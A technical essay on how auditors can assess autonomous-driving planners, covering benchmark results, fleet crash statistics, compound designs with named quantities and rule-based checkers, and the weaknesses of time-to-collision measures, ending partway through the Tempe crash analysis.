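*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) presented a rule-based planner that clearly beat the learned planners it was compared with in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city traffic. The planner finds the centre line of the lane it should follow and creates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions. It briefly simulates each path, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. It did poorly in open-loop tests, which measure how closely a planner copies a human's exact path rather than how well it drives. A version with a small learned component, which adjusted only the later part of the path, won that year's nuPlan competition.

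That result no longer holds. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning with a simple reward based on completing the route. It scored 91.3 out of 100 on nuPlan when other traffic repeated its recorded movements and 90.6 when other traffic reacted, roughly level with the 2023 rule-based planner. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, describes a planner that learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. The planner set new records on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, without having seen any human driving.

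All the planners in the 2023 and later results, rule-based and learned, receive a map and the positions and speeds of other road users, so the results don't compare engineered inputs with camera images. They show that between 2023 and 2025 a learned planner caught up with hand-written rules when both worked from named quantities. Like the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the new planners give an auditor meaningful inputs but an opaque decision rule, though they have far more inputs.

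Comparing their scores with those of a camera-based system would be unfair, because the benchmark gives the object-level planner error-free data about its surroundings, such as the position of a car 40 metres ahead. A camera-based system has to detect that car itself, possibly in rain or behind a van, and its score reflects any mistakes it makes in doing so.

The benchmark is also biased in the other direction, against learned representations. Road users in this kind of simulation are moving boxes with no eyes, so a network that had learned to read a pedestrian's gaze would gain nothing from it. The benchmark therefore can't test the information-loss argument. A fair comparison would give both designs the same sensors, make the object-level planner rely on real perception, and run both in closed loop with realistic images and realistic human behaviour.

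The companies' own statements don't fill this gap. Kendall points out that Wayve showed its system to journalists in Tokyo four months after first driving there. This is good evidence that the network adapts quickly, but it doesn't show how often the cars crash. IoT Insider reported that when Wayve began carrying passengers in London through Uber, a trained driver stayed in the car to supervise. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told reporters that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no test results to support this claim and notes that the standards Waymo promotes favor it competitively.

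### How many miles would be enough

Real crashes avoid the problems of simulation, but deaths are so rare that they take a very long time to measure. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = exp(−r × n)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting exp(−r × n) = 0.05 gives r × n = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. A 2016 report by the research organisation RAND used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

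n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quoted this figure on a safety engineers' mailing list four days after the Tempe crash. RAND had added that 100 cars driving day and night, averaging 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. The figure has barely changed since, as NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles.

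The test is demanding even for a very safe fleet. A fleet that causes deaths at a fifth of the human rate would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 55% chance of causing none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers by a particular margin takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but criticises the statistical approximation behind it as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

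### What a driverless fleet's record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to RAND's distance. They drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison is limited to surface streets in those five areas.

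Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. The table gives Waymo's figures in crashes per million miles. The last column gives the distance that would have to be driven without any such crash to show a rate below the human one. As with deaths, this is 3 divided by the human rate.

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.8 million |
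| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 14 million |

In absolute terms, the last row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, so counting it once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

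Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes people don't report to the police, and this adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Empty cars could also distort the comparison, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag deployments is equally large. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

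An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar result with a smaller sample. IIHS researchers examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

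IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The same comparison isn't possible for Tesla's robotaxis, so the industry's strongest behavioural evidence doesn't cover a purely end-to-end fleet.

Waymo's cars combine the two approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large Waymo model whose parts pass learned numbers to one another and train together, as supporters of learned representations recommend. The model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and road layouts, and a separate layer checks the paths it proposes. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models over the years. The crash record covers that whole change, so it can't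 show how much of the safety comes from the learned parts, the explicit objects, the checks, or the lidar and radar that Tesla's cars lack.

A low average also doesn't complete an audit. One contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that concentrations of risk matter as well as the overall rate. Waymo's data is somewhat uneven in this way. Injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. The overall rate doesn't show what causes the difference, or whether the Waymo was the car in front. It also doesn't cover conditions the cars haven't met. The cities in the comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about braking on snow. Waymo itself doesn't treat its crash record as proof that the cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement before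 each release, using a safety case and approval criteria.

### When the software changes

The usual objection to mileage evidence is that it was collected on software that no longer exists. A company may need years to accumulate 275 million miles, and will update the network many times in that time. Even a small change to a network's parameters can alter its behaviour in situations the engineers weren't thinking about.

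Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in road safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine systems from several manufacturers to find the effect of the technology as a whole. Recent software also accounts for most of the total miles because the fleet has grown so quickly. Earlier results partly support this reply. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, which found an 80% lower injury crash rate over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. Those miles make up less than 3% of the present total, over which the reduction is 82%. The methods differ somewhat, but there is no sign that years of updates have reduced the advantage.

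A stable average still doesn't guarantee that the next update is safe. This objection is strong for deaths but weak for injuries, because road data would reveal a rise in injuries much sooner. In 2 million miles, human drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes and Waymo's cars one or two, so an update that brought injuries back to the human level would soon be noticeable. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need about three weeks without a serious crash to show that a new version was no worse than human drivers on that measure, and more than a year without a death to show the same for deaths.

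Developers get all of this evidence only after the new version is carrying passengers, so before release they depend on simulation. Tesla reruns old failures with each new network, including a case in which an earlier version drove a little too close to a pedestrian, and alters recorded scenes so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. Such tests can catch the return of a known fault, but they cover only situations that someone recorded or thought to create. Mathematical proofs also stop applying after an update, because they hold for one exact set of parameters. But where a controller has a few named inputs, engineers can rerun the proofs on the new version before release.

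## The case for combining learned driving with named quantities and checks

General Motors, Mobileye, Aurora, NVIDIA and Waymo all describe designs in which a network learns to drive but the system still uses physical quantities. The software may estimate these quantities as an intermediate step, use them to compare possible paths, or block a path that leaves too little room.

Some of these companies call the approach compound AI. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the version at General Motors (GM). One part of the network combines the sensor data into embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers. Decoders turn some of this information into maps and tracks of road users that an engineer can read. The part that generates the car's path receives the embeddings as well as the maps and tracks, so a pedestrian's gaze could affect the path even if no track records it. Guardrails then test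 the path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) also uses the term "compound", but for a more divided system, with separate models for sensing, planning and acting. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, classes Waymo as compound too, and Tesla as end-to-end. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules together and adds rule-based guardrails. Readers can therefore learn little from the label about how much of a decision passes through readable quantities.

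These companies accept much of the argument for learning. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, points out that no simple set of logical statements can determine when to change lanes on a busy freeway. The gap may be tight, the driver behind it may or may not be slowing down to make room, and the exit may be close. Aurora's trucks learn such judgements from expert drivers. But a truck must always stop at a red light, and Urmson would rather write that rule down than hope a network learns it. He expects developers of purely end-to-end systems to add patches anyway, for example to make a car stop fully at stop signs that human drivers tend to roll through. He offers no measurements to support this prediction.

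### Networks that also output objects and predictions

UniAD, a 2023 research model, combined perception, planning and the steps between them in one network while still producing readable intermediate outputs. The version in *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for such models, takes images from eight cameras at four moments and converts them into a grid of learned numbers laid out like a view from above. Further stages track road users, map the road, and predict how road users will move and which areas they will occupy. The last stage plans the car's path.

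"Task queries" connect these stages, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). A query is a list of learned numbers that stands for something in the scene, such as the car ahead in the braking example. A decoder can turn the query into a box 40 metres away and a predicted path, but the next stage uses the query, which may carry more information than the box and path do. Guan and colleagues call UniAD a turning point because it organised all these tasks around the final plan instead of treating good detection as a goal in itself.

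Later models kept the readable outputs but changed the design. VAD represents the scene as vectors, and PARA-Drive runs the tasks in parallel. *UniLION* (2025) produces objects, tracks, a map, occupied space, predicted motion and a plan from one shared representation. Waymo says the explicit objects its large model produces can be used to check the car's path as it drives, run simulations efficiently, and provide training feedback that engineers can verify.

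Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, uses a vehicle that stays stopped at a green light to illustrate how this combination helps an audit. If the learned system makes internal predictions, an engineer can check each step as they would in a modular system, including whether the software wrongly expected another driver to run a red light. Without those predictions, Bagnell says, engineers can only find more training data, retrain the network and hope that fixes the problem.

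Bagnell also argues that named predictions greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose traffic lights can have 100 different appearances and nearby traffic 1,000 different arrangements. Testing every pairing takes 100,000 cases. Testing the light reader alone takes 100 cases, and testing the planner with each arrangement and each of three colours takes 3,000. The total is then 3,100. But testing the parts separately is safe only if the planner receives no information about the light except its colour. In a design like GM's, where embeddings also reach the planner, an odd-looking light could affect the path even when the system reads its colour correctly. Supporters of learning like this design because the planner gets that extra information, but the same information weakens the argument for testing the parts separately.

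An even more basic problem arises when a side branch feeds only a display. In PARA-Drive, which Weng and others built at NVIDIA, parallel branches from a shared encoder produce the outputs for objects, maps and motion, and the planner doesn't use those outputs.

*NAVSIM* reports an experiment with TransFuser, a simpler network that plans from cameras and lidar and also outputs objects and a labelled overhead picture of the road. When it was trained without the object output, its driving score stayed at 84.0 out of 100. Without the road picture, the score fell to 81.6, below the range of 83.3 to 84.4 from three training runs with the standard settings. Learning to label the road apparently helped the network plan, but learning to draw boxes around objects did not. A network trained with both outputs may still use the boxes, but since a network can plan equally well without them, their presence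 on a screen is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

A display of traffic can also hide a network's reliance on the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that data on the car's own motion had a disproportionate influence on VAD's plan, based on tests that added noise separately to that data and to the camera information. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to VAD's design, which mixes motion data into the scene representation early and so creates a shortcut to the plan.

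On an older benchmark, a small network with no cameras matched the leading models, largely because about three quarters of the scenes were simple straight driving. Driving without sensor data works less well on harder scenes. After *NAVSIM* removed the easy ones, a network given only the car's motion and navigation goal scored 65.6, while every model with sensors scored above 83.

GM's design partly answers this objection because its tracks and maps feed into the path generator, but the generator could still produce the path from the embeddings alone. Agarwal reports no test of this, though an engineer could run one by changing the tracked distance to the car ahead from 40 metres to 80, leaving the embeddings unchanged, and seeing whether the planned path changes.

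Bagnell replies that he doesn't expect to see arbitrarily deep into a statistical model, just as a person can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why. He wants internal predictions, such as the state of a signal or the speed of another vehicle, at the points where driving has natural divisions. These would let an investigator find the stage where an error arose, much as the records of the Tempe crash did.

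### Planners that score candidate paths

A named quantity has a more certain role if the planner uses it to choose between paths. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora does this. The software generates many paths that a truck can physically follow, ranks them, starts to follow the best one, and repeats the process many times a second as new sensor data arrives. Engineers can add fixed rules to the ranking, such as that the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another.

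The most widely used public example of such criteria is the PDM score, which *NAVSIM* uses to grade planners. It takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, the 2023 rule-based planner, which used the same score to choose its own path. The benchmark asks a planner for a four-second path, simulates it at ten steps per second, and calculates:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

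NC ("no collisions") is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user, or 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what a safe rule-based planner could achieve. C is comfort, which depends on limits to acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

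The TTC term is pass or fail. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 if the TTC falls below a set threshold at any step. The TTC at each step is the time until the car would collide if it kept its current speed and heading.

The table applies the formula to three paths in the braking example. It assumes a TTC threshold of 1 second, a safe progress limit of 90 metres, and comfort limits that allow braking at 2 metres per second squared but not at 8.

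| Path over four seconds | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² from the start | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Hold 25 m/s for three seconds, then brake at 8 m/s² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Hold 25 m/s and hit the car ahead | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second path stops 4 metres short of the other car's bumper at the end of the four seconds, but its time to collision drops just below 1 second on the way. An auditor can see exactly how much the failed criteria counted against the path.

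The weights also show value judgements that are normally hidden in a learned planner. A comfortable path scores 7/12, or 0.58, whether it makes full progress but fails the TTC check or passes the check but makes no progress. People can dispute that equivalence without understanding neural networks. The choice of weights may matter less in practice than it seems, since giving the terms equal weight left the top three places in the benchmark's 2024 competition unchanged.

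Researchers still use the original formula, for example in *ReactDrive* (2026). An extended version adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and comfort. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), which presents another planner that scores paths, lists TTC at 5 of 16 points in this version, down from 5 of 12. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the extended score also does not penalize a path for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene.

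A benchmark can calculate these terms from recorded positions, but a car on the road has to estimate them from its sensors. The winner of the 2024 competition, which NVIDIA identifies as its own research group's model Hydra-MDP, did this. It extended TransFuser with a network that predicts each score for many sample paths. It combined these scores with one for similarity to human driving and chose the path with the best total. Hydra-MDP scored 91.3 on the public test, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser and 94.8 for human drivers. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on the same criteria the benchmark measures.

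This arrangement gives an auditor more than a side display does, because the predicted TTC score enters the sum that selects the path. Changing that score can change what the car does, and a log could show which criterion ruled out each alternative. But the prediction comes from an opaque network, which may give a path a failing TTC score without showing which vehicle was responsible. The human-likeness score has no physical unit, and the more weight it carries, the less the named criteria explain. Aurora has the same difficulty, because its ranking depends mainly on a learned function that favours what expert drivers did. Finding out what the network computes before it produces these scores requires experiments on its internal activity.

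A good score is also limited evidence of good driving. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that other road users in the test follow their recorded movements whatever the car does, and that the planner cannot revise its path. *NAVSIM* compared 151 rule-based and learned planners and found that the PDM score correlated with their closed-loop results better than older measures based on distance from a human's path did, but it warns that a high score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving.

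### A checker that can overrule the planner

The best of several candidate paths may still be dangerous, so many compound designs add a separate checker with fixed limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a well-known set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye, where the three worked, says RSS encodes safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

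"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to using miles driven as evidence of safety. It argues that society will accept driverless cars only if they cause deaths at about a thousandth of the human rate, or one per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles.

RSS doesn't promise that a car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. Instead, it sets out what a car must do to avoid causing a crash, allowing for reasonable mistakes by others. When one car follows another in the same lane, the gap must be long enough for a specific worst case. The front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is:

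d = max(0, v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − v_f² ÷ (2 × B))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time, then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car must allow for.

In the running example, the speeds are 25 and 15 metres per second. The assumed response time is 0.5 seconds, the assumed acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the assumed braking is 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

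- During its response time, the rear car covers 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 12.9 metres and speeds up to 26.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 26.5² ÷ (2 × 4) = 87.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 15² ÷ (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres.

The minimum distance is therefore 12.9 + 87.8 − 14.1 = 86.6 metres. The actual gap is 40 metres, less than half of that, even though the TTC is 4 seconds.

The two measures differ because TTC assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, while RSS allows for it to brake hard. If it did, it would stop 54 metres ahead of the rear car's present position. The rear car would need 91 metres to stop if it reacted after half a second and braked at 4 metres per second squared, even if it didn't accelerate before braking. If both cars had been holding their speeds, the gap would have become too short under RSS about 4.7 seconds earlier, when the TTC was still 8.7 seconds.

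Once the gap is too short, the rear car must respond. After its response time, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. Before any crash, the gap must shrink to the safe minimum, and at that moment the rear car still has room to respond as required.

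*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this rule in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about physical systems, and extends the guarantee to working code. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, observes that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a method for driving. The RSS proof holds whatever network proposes the path, unlike a proof about one particular network.

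But the guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and doesn't accelerate during its response time, the minimum distance drops to 37.5 metres, and the 40-metre gap passes. Stricter values make the car safer but less useful. With both cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the original values require a gap of about 62 metres, or 2.5 seconds. In heavy traffic, other drivers may well pull into a gap that long. The values are assumptions that a regulator can read and dispute, unlike a network's parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle them, and suggest different values for wet or icy roads.

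A rule of this kind can overrule a planner only if it sits between the planner and the controls. A diagram of NVIDIA's Halos safety system shows this arrangement (NVIDIA, 2025). An end-to-end model runs alongside a modular system, guardrails assess the end-to-end plan, and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its more recent software as deterministic and rule-based. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks".

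In the braking example, a checker that used the RSS distance rule would reject the learned planner's proposal to hold 25 metres per second. From the two speeds, it would calculate a minimum gap of 86.6 metres, but the actual gap is 40 metres. The car would then follow a fallback plan that brakes. A log of these numbers would fully explain the veto, but not why the network proposed to hold its speed.

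GM accepts this objection. Agarwal writes that guardrails around an end-to-end model improve safety but leave the model hard to inspect and validate. GM therefore also wants readable tracks and maps inside the system, which again raises the question of whether the path generator uses them.

Bagnell defends fixed rules for a different reason. They matter most in very rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway, where there may be no expert driving to learn from and even experts may react badly. For someone approving a fleet, a firm limit on what the car can do in such cases may be more useful than an explanation of one proposal. But the limit doesn't help with poor choices that stay within it, such as braking needlessly in front of a lorry.

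A checker also needs reliable measurements. Bagnell notes that engineers can't write a rule against leaving the roadway unless the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway", and the RSS rule needs the gap between two cars and their speeds. In GM's design, the guardrails can use the same decoded tracks as the path generator. If perception misses the car ahead, the guardrails and the path generator may both miss it, and the checker could approve a path that runs into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object, and Mobileye combines cameras, radar and lidar for the same reason. An auditor therefore has to establish whether the checker's rule is correct and where its measurements come from.

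## Whether a physical quantity tells the auditor what it seems to

When a log gives the time-to-collision (TTC) as 4 seconds, that figure comes from a formula applied to estimates of gap and speed, and the controller may respond to it in a way nobody intended. An auditor who relies on the name alone can therefore misjudge what the figure measures, how accurate it is, or how it affects the controller's decisions.

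### What the formula leaves out

The 4 seconds in the running example hold only if both cars keep their speeds. Suppose the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by 10t metres because of the initial closing speed, and by another ½ × 6 × t² metres because of the braking. The cars meet when:

10t + 3t² = 40, which gives t ≈ 2.3 s

The car ahead has almost stopped by the time the rear car hits it, so they collide at a relative speed of about 24 metres per second instead of 10. When the braking starts, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds however hard the driver ahead brakes.

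The formula does even worse when the speeds are equal. If both cars are doing 25 metres per second, 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, the same as on an empty road. Yet if the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the rear car brakes just as hard half a second later, they collide about 1.9 seconds after the front car starts braking. The rule "brake when TTC falls below 4 seconds" therefore lets a car follow this closely, though an auditor who reads it might conclude that the car keeps its distance.

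The same TTC can also call for very different responses. If the car ahead holds its speed, the steady braking needed to avoid contact equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 4 seconds, that is 1.25 metres per second squared for a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but 3.75 for a closing speed of 30. On ice that allows braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the car would crash even at the lower closing speed unless it could steer away. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* therefore advises interpreting a TTC in light of what the vehicle can do and where it is.

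Researchers have proposed dozens of related measures, and several fix one of these faults. The table shows four of them applied to the running example at the moment when the car ahead either holds its speed or begins to brake.

| Measure | What it computes | Car ahead holds 15 m/s | Car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Time to impact at constant speeds | 4 s | 4 s |
| Modified TTC | Time to impact if present accelerations continue | 4 s | 2.3 s |
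| Time headway | Time for the rear car to reach the front car's present position | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Required braking | Steady braking that just avoids contact | 1.25 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |

Modified TTC and required braking both change when the car ahead brakes, but they need that car's acceleration, which is harder to measure than its speed. They also assume that its driver will keep braking at the same rate. Time headway flags the 5-metre gap, which it puts at 0.2 seconds, and several countries use it to recommend following distances and set fines. But it leaves out the speed of the car ahead. The RSS safe distance allows for hard braking before it happens, although *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* cites work showing that it does not cover some cases involving slopes, road surfaces and uncertain perception.

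### Crossing paths

At a junction, TTC can be infinite even when two cars are about to collide. Suppose the front bumper of a car doing 15 metres per second is 45 metres from the point where its path crosses that of a second car. The second car's front bumper is 32 metres from the same point, and it is doing 10 metres per second. The first car arrives after 3.0 seconds and the second after 3.2. If the software treats each car as a single point, the two points are never in the same place at the same time, so the TTC is infinite. But if both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, the second drives into the side of the first after about 3.1 seconds.

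One fix is to predict the whole area each vehicle will occupy and find when those areas first overlap. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews this two-dimensional TTC and other measures, and concludes that none is valid in every situation. It cites a 2024 study in which one-dimensional values differed from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even when the TTC was below 1.5 seconds. The two-dimensional version also requires the perception system to estimate each road user's heading and outline continuously.

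Post-encroachment time, another common measure for junctions, is the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. It is less sensitive to tracking errors and suits an investigator reviewing a near miss. A controller can't use the observed value to avoid that near miss, because nobody knows it until the second road user has arrived. Software can predict the value beforehand, but the prediction again depends on a motion model.

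Measures that depend on a predicted collision can also jump when the danger has hardly changed. In the running example, the rear car travels 100 metres in 4 seconds. If its heading changes by just over 1 degree, its predicted path shifts 2 metres to the side, enough to clear a car 2 metres wide, and the TTC jumps from 4 seconds to infinity. A log that alternates between these two values may therefore reflect a slight wobble in the steering.

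*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticizes most safety benchmarks for automated driving for still using TTC, which treats collision avoidance as a one-dimensional problem. It proposes instead measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. In the running example, moving 2 metres sideways over 4 seconds requires an acceleration of only 0.25 metres per second squared, a fifth of what braking requires. This figure better describes how easily the car could avoid the collision, provided the next lane is empty.

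### Do these measures predict crashes?

A quantity can be imperfect in theory and still give good warnings, but for most of these quantities there is little evidence that they do. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* assessed 43 measures and found that for many of them the literature offered no suitable evidence of properties such as validity. In a worked example, the paper chose measures for a left turn across oncoming traffic and discarded TTC and seven others because simple motion models may not predict a collision for long enough.

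There is also no agreed TTC below which a situation counts as dangerous. A common threshold is 1.5 seconds, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that many encounters below it end safely. They find no consensus on what values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds mean. In their view, such measures can rank situations by severity but can't give the absolute crash risk. Statistical methods can estimate that risk by extrapolating from near misses, but they depend on hard-to-check assumptions about extremely rare events.

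Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested several measures on recordings of real drivers from two collections, 100-Car and SHRP2. They kept the SHRP2 crashes for testing on unfamiliar data. Each measure raised an alarm when it crossed a threshold. The percentages below show how often a measure raised no alarm during safe driving, averaged over the thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous events. The last column gives the longest average warning time each measure gave while at least 90% of its alarms were correct.

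| Risk measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 crashes | Warning before SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 52.0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (a predicted post-encroachment time) | 84.0% | 44.2% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index (braking needed to avoid conflict) | 83.9% | 45.0% | 2.1 s |
| Network trained on normal spacing between vehicles | 82.8% | 76.5% | 2.6 s |
| Network trained on comparisons of risk | 97.1% | 85.9% | 6.0 s |

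The network in the last row is the researchers' own. It learned from pairs of moments, one presumably more dangerous than the other, such as a moment just before a crash and one a little earlier. The comparison probably makes the network look somewhat better than it is, because the safe recordings excluded any braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, and harmless hard braking is the sort of event that might cause false alarms. Still, the three formulas lost so much accuracy on the second collection that it would be unwise to treat any of them as a calibrated measure of risk.

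All five methods used the same 13 inputs, including the gap, the speeds, the headings and the sizes of the vehicles. These inputs evidently held enough information for a much better warning than the formulas produced, which is a problem for anyone who wants both named inputs and a simple rule. A weighted sum of the emergency index, time advantage and the spacing network is an intermediate option, and it scored 96.5% on the 100-Car data. An engineer can read its weights, but the spacing network is itself opaque.

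A weak formula does more harm when engineers train a controller on it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a penalty that applies only when the time to collision (TTC) drops below a threshold, and often grows as the TTC shrinks. The review favours TTC over headway or distance because a small TTC demands an immediate response and a small gap may not. This is reasonable for detecting emergencies, but a controller with no other safety penalty could follow 5 metres behind a car at equal speed without being penalised. The review also recommends a separate penalty for collisions, which would at least penalise the controller if following that closely led to a crash.

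### Where the measurements come from

Even a perfect formula needs a gap and a speed as inputs, and in most cars a learned perception network supplies at least part of both. An auditor can then read the controller but not the network behind its inputs. Salah and colleagues note that research on these safety measures has largely accepted the underlying tracks without examining their errors.

Small errors matter because software often calculates speed from successive positions. In the running example, the gap shrinks by 1 metre every tenth of a second. If each distance reading can be off by up to half a metre, the measured change can be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres. The calculated closing speed is then between 0 and 20 metres per second, and the TTC is anywhere from 2 seconds to infinity. Measuring over a full second narrows the TTC to roughly 3.6 to 4.4 seconds, but the speed is then an average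 over that second, so it lags if the car ahead brakes. Radar can avoid part of this problem by measuring speed directly.

Tracking errors also tend to occur where road users are negotiating who goes first, according to Salah and colleagues. A tracker may lose a road user behind another vehicle or swap the identities of two road users. A perception system can therefore do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks that are useless for judging a conflict. Their review concerns roadside sensors, but a car's perception system failed in a similar way in the Tempe crash.

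### The pedestrian in Tempe

Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why this early detection did not prevent the collision. The software gave each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle. It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of that class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the past positions. An object reclassified as "other" had no goal either, so the system assumed it would stay where it was.

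| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
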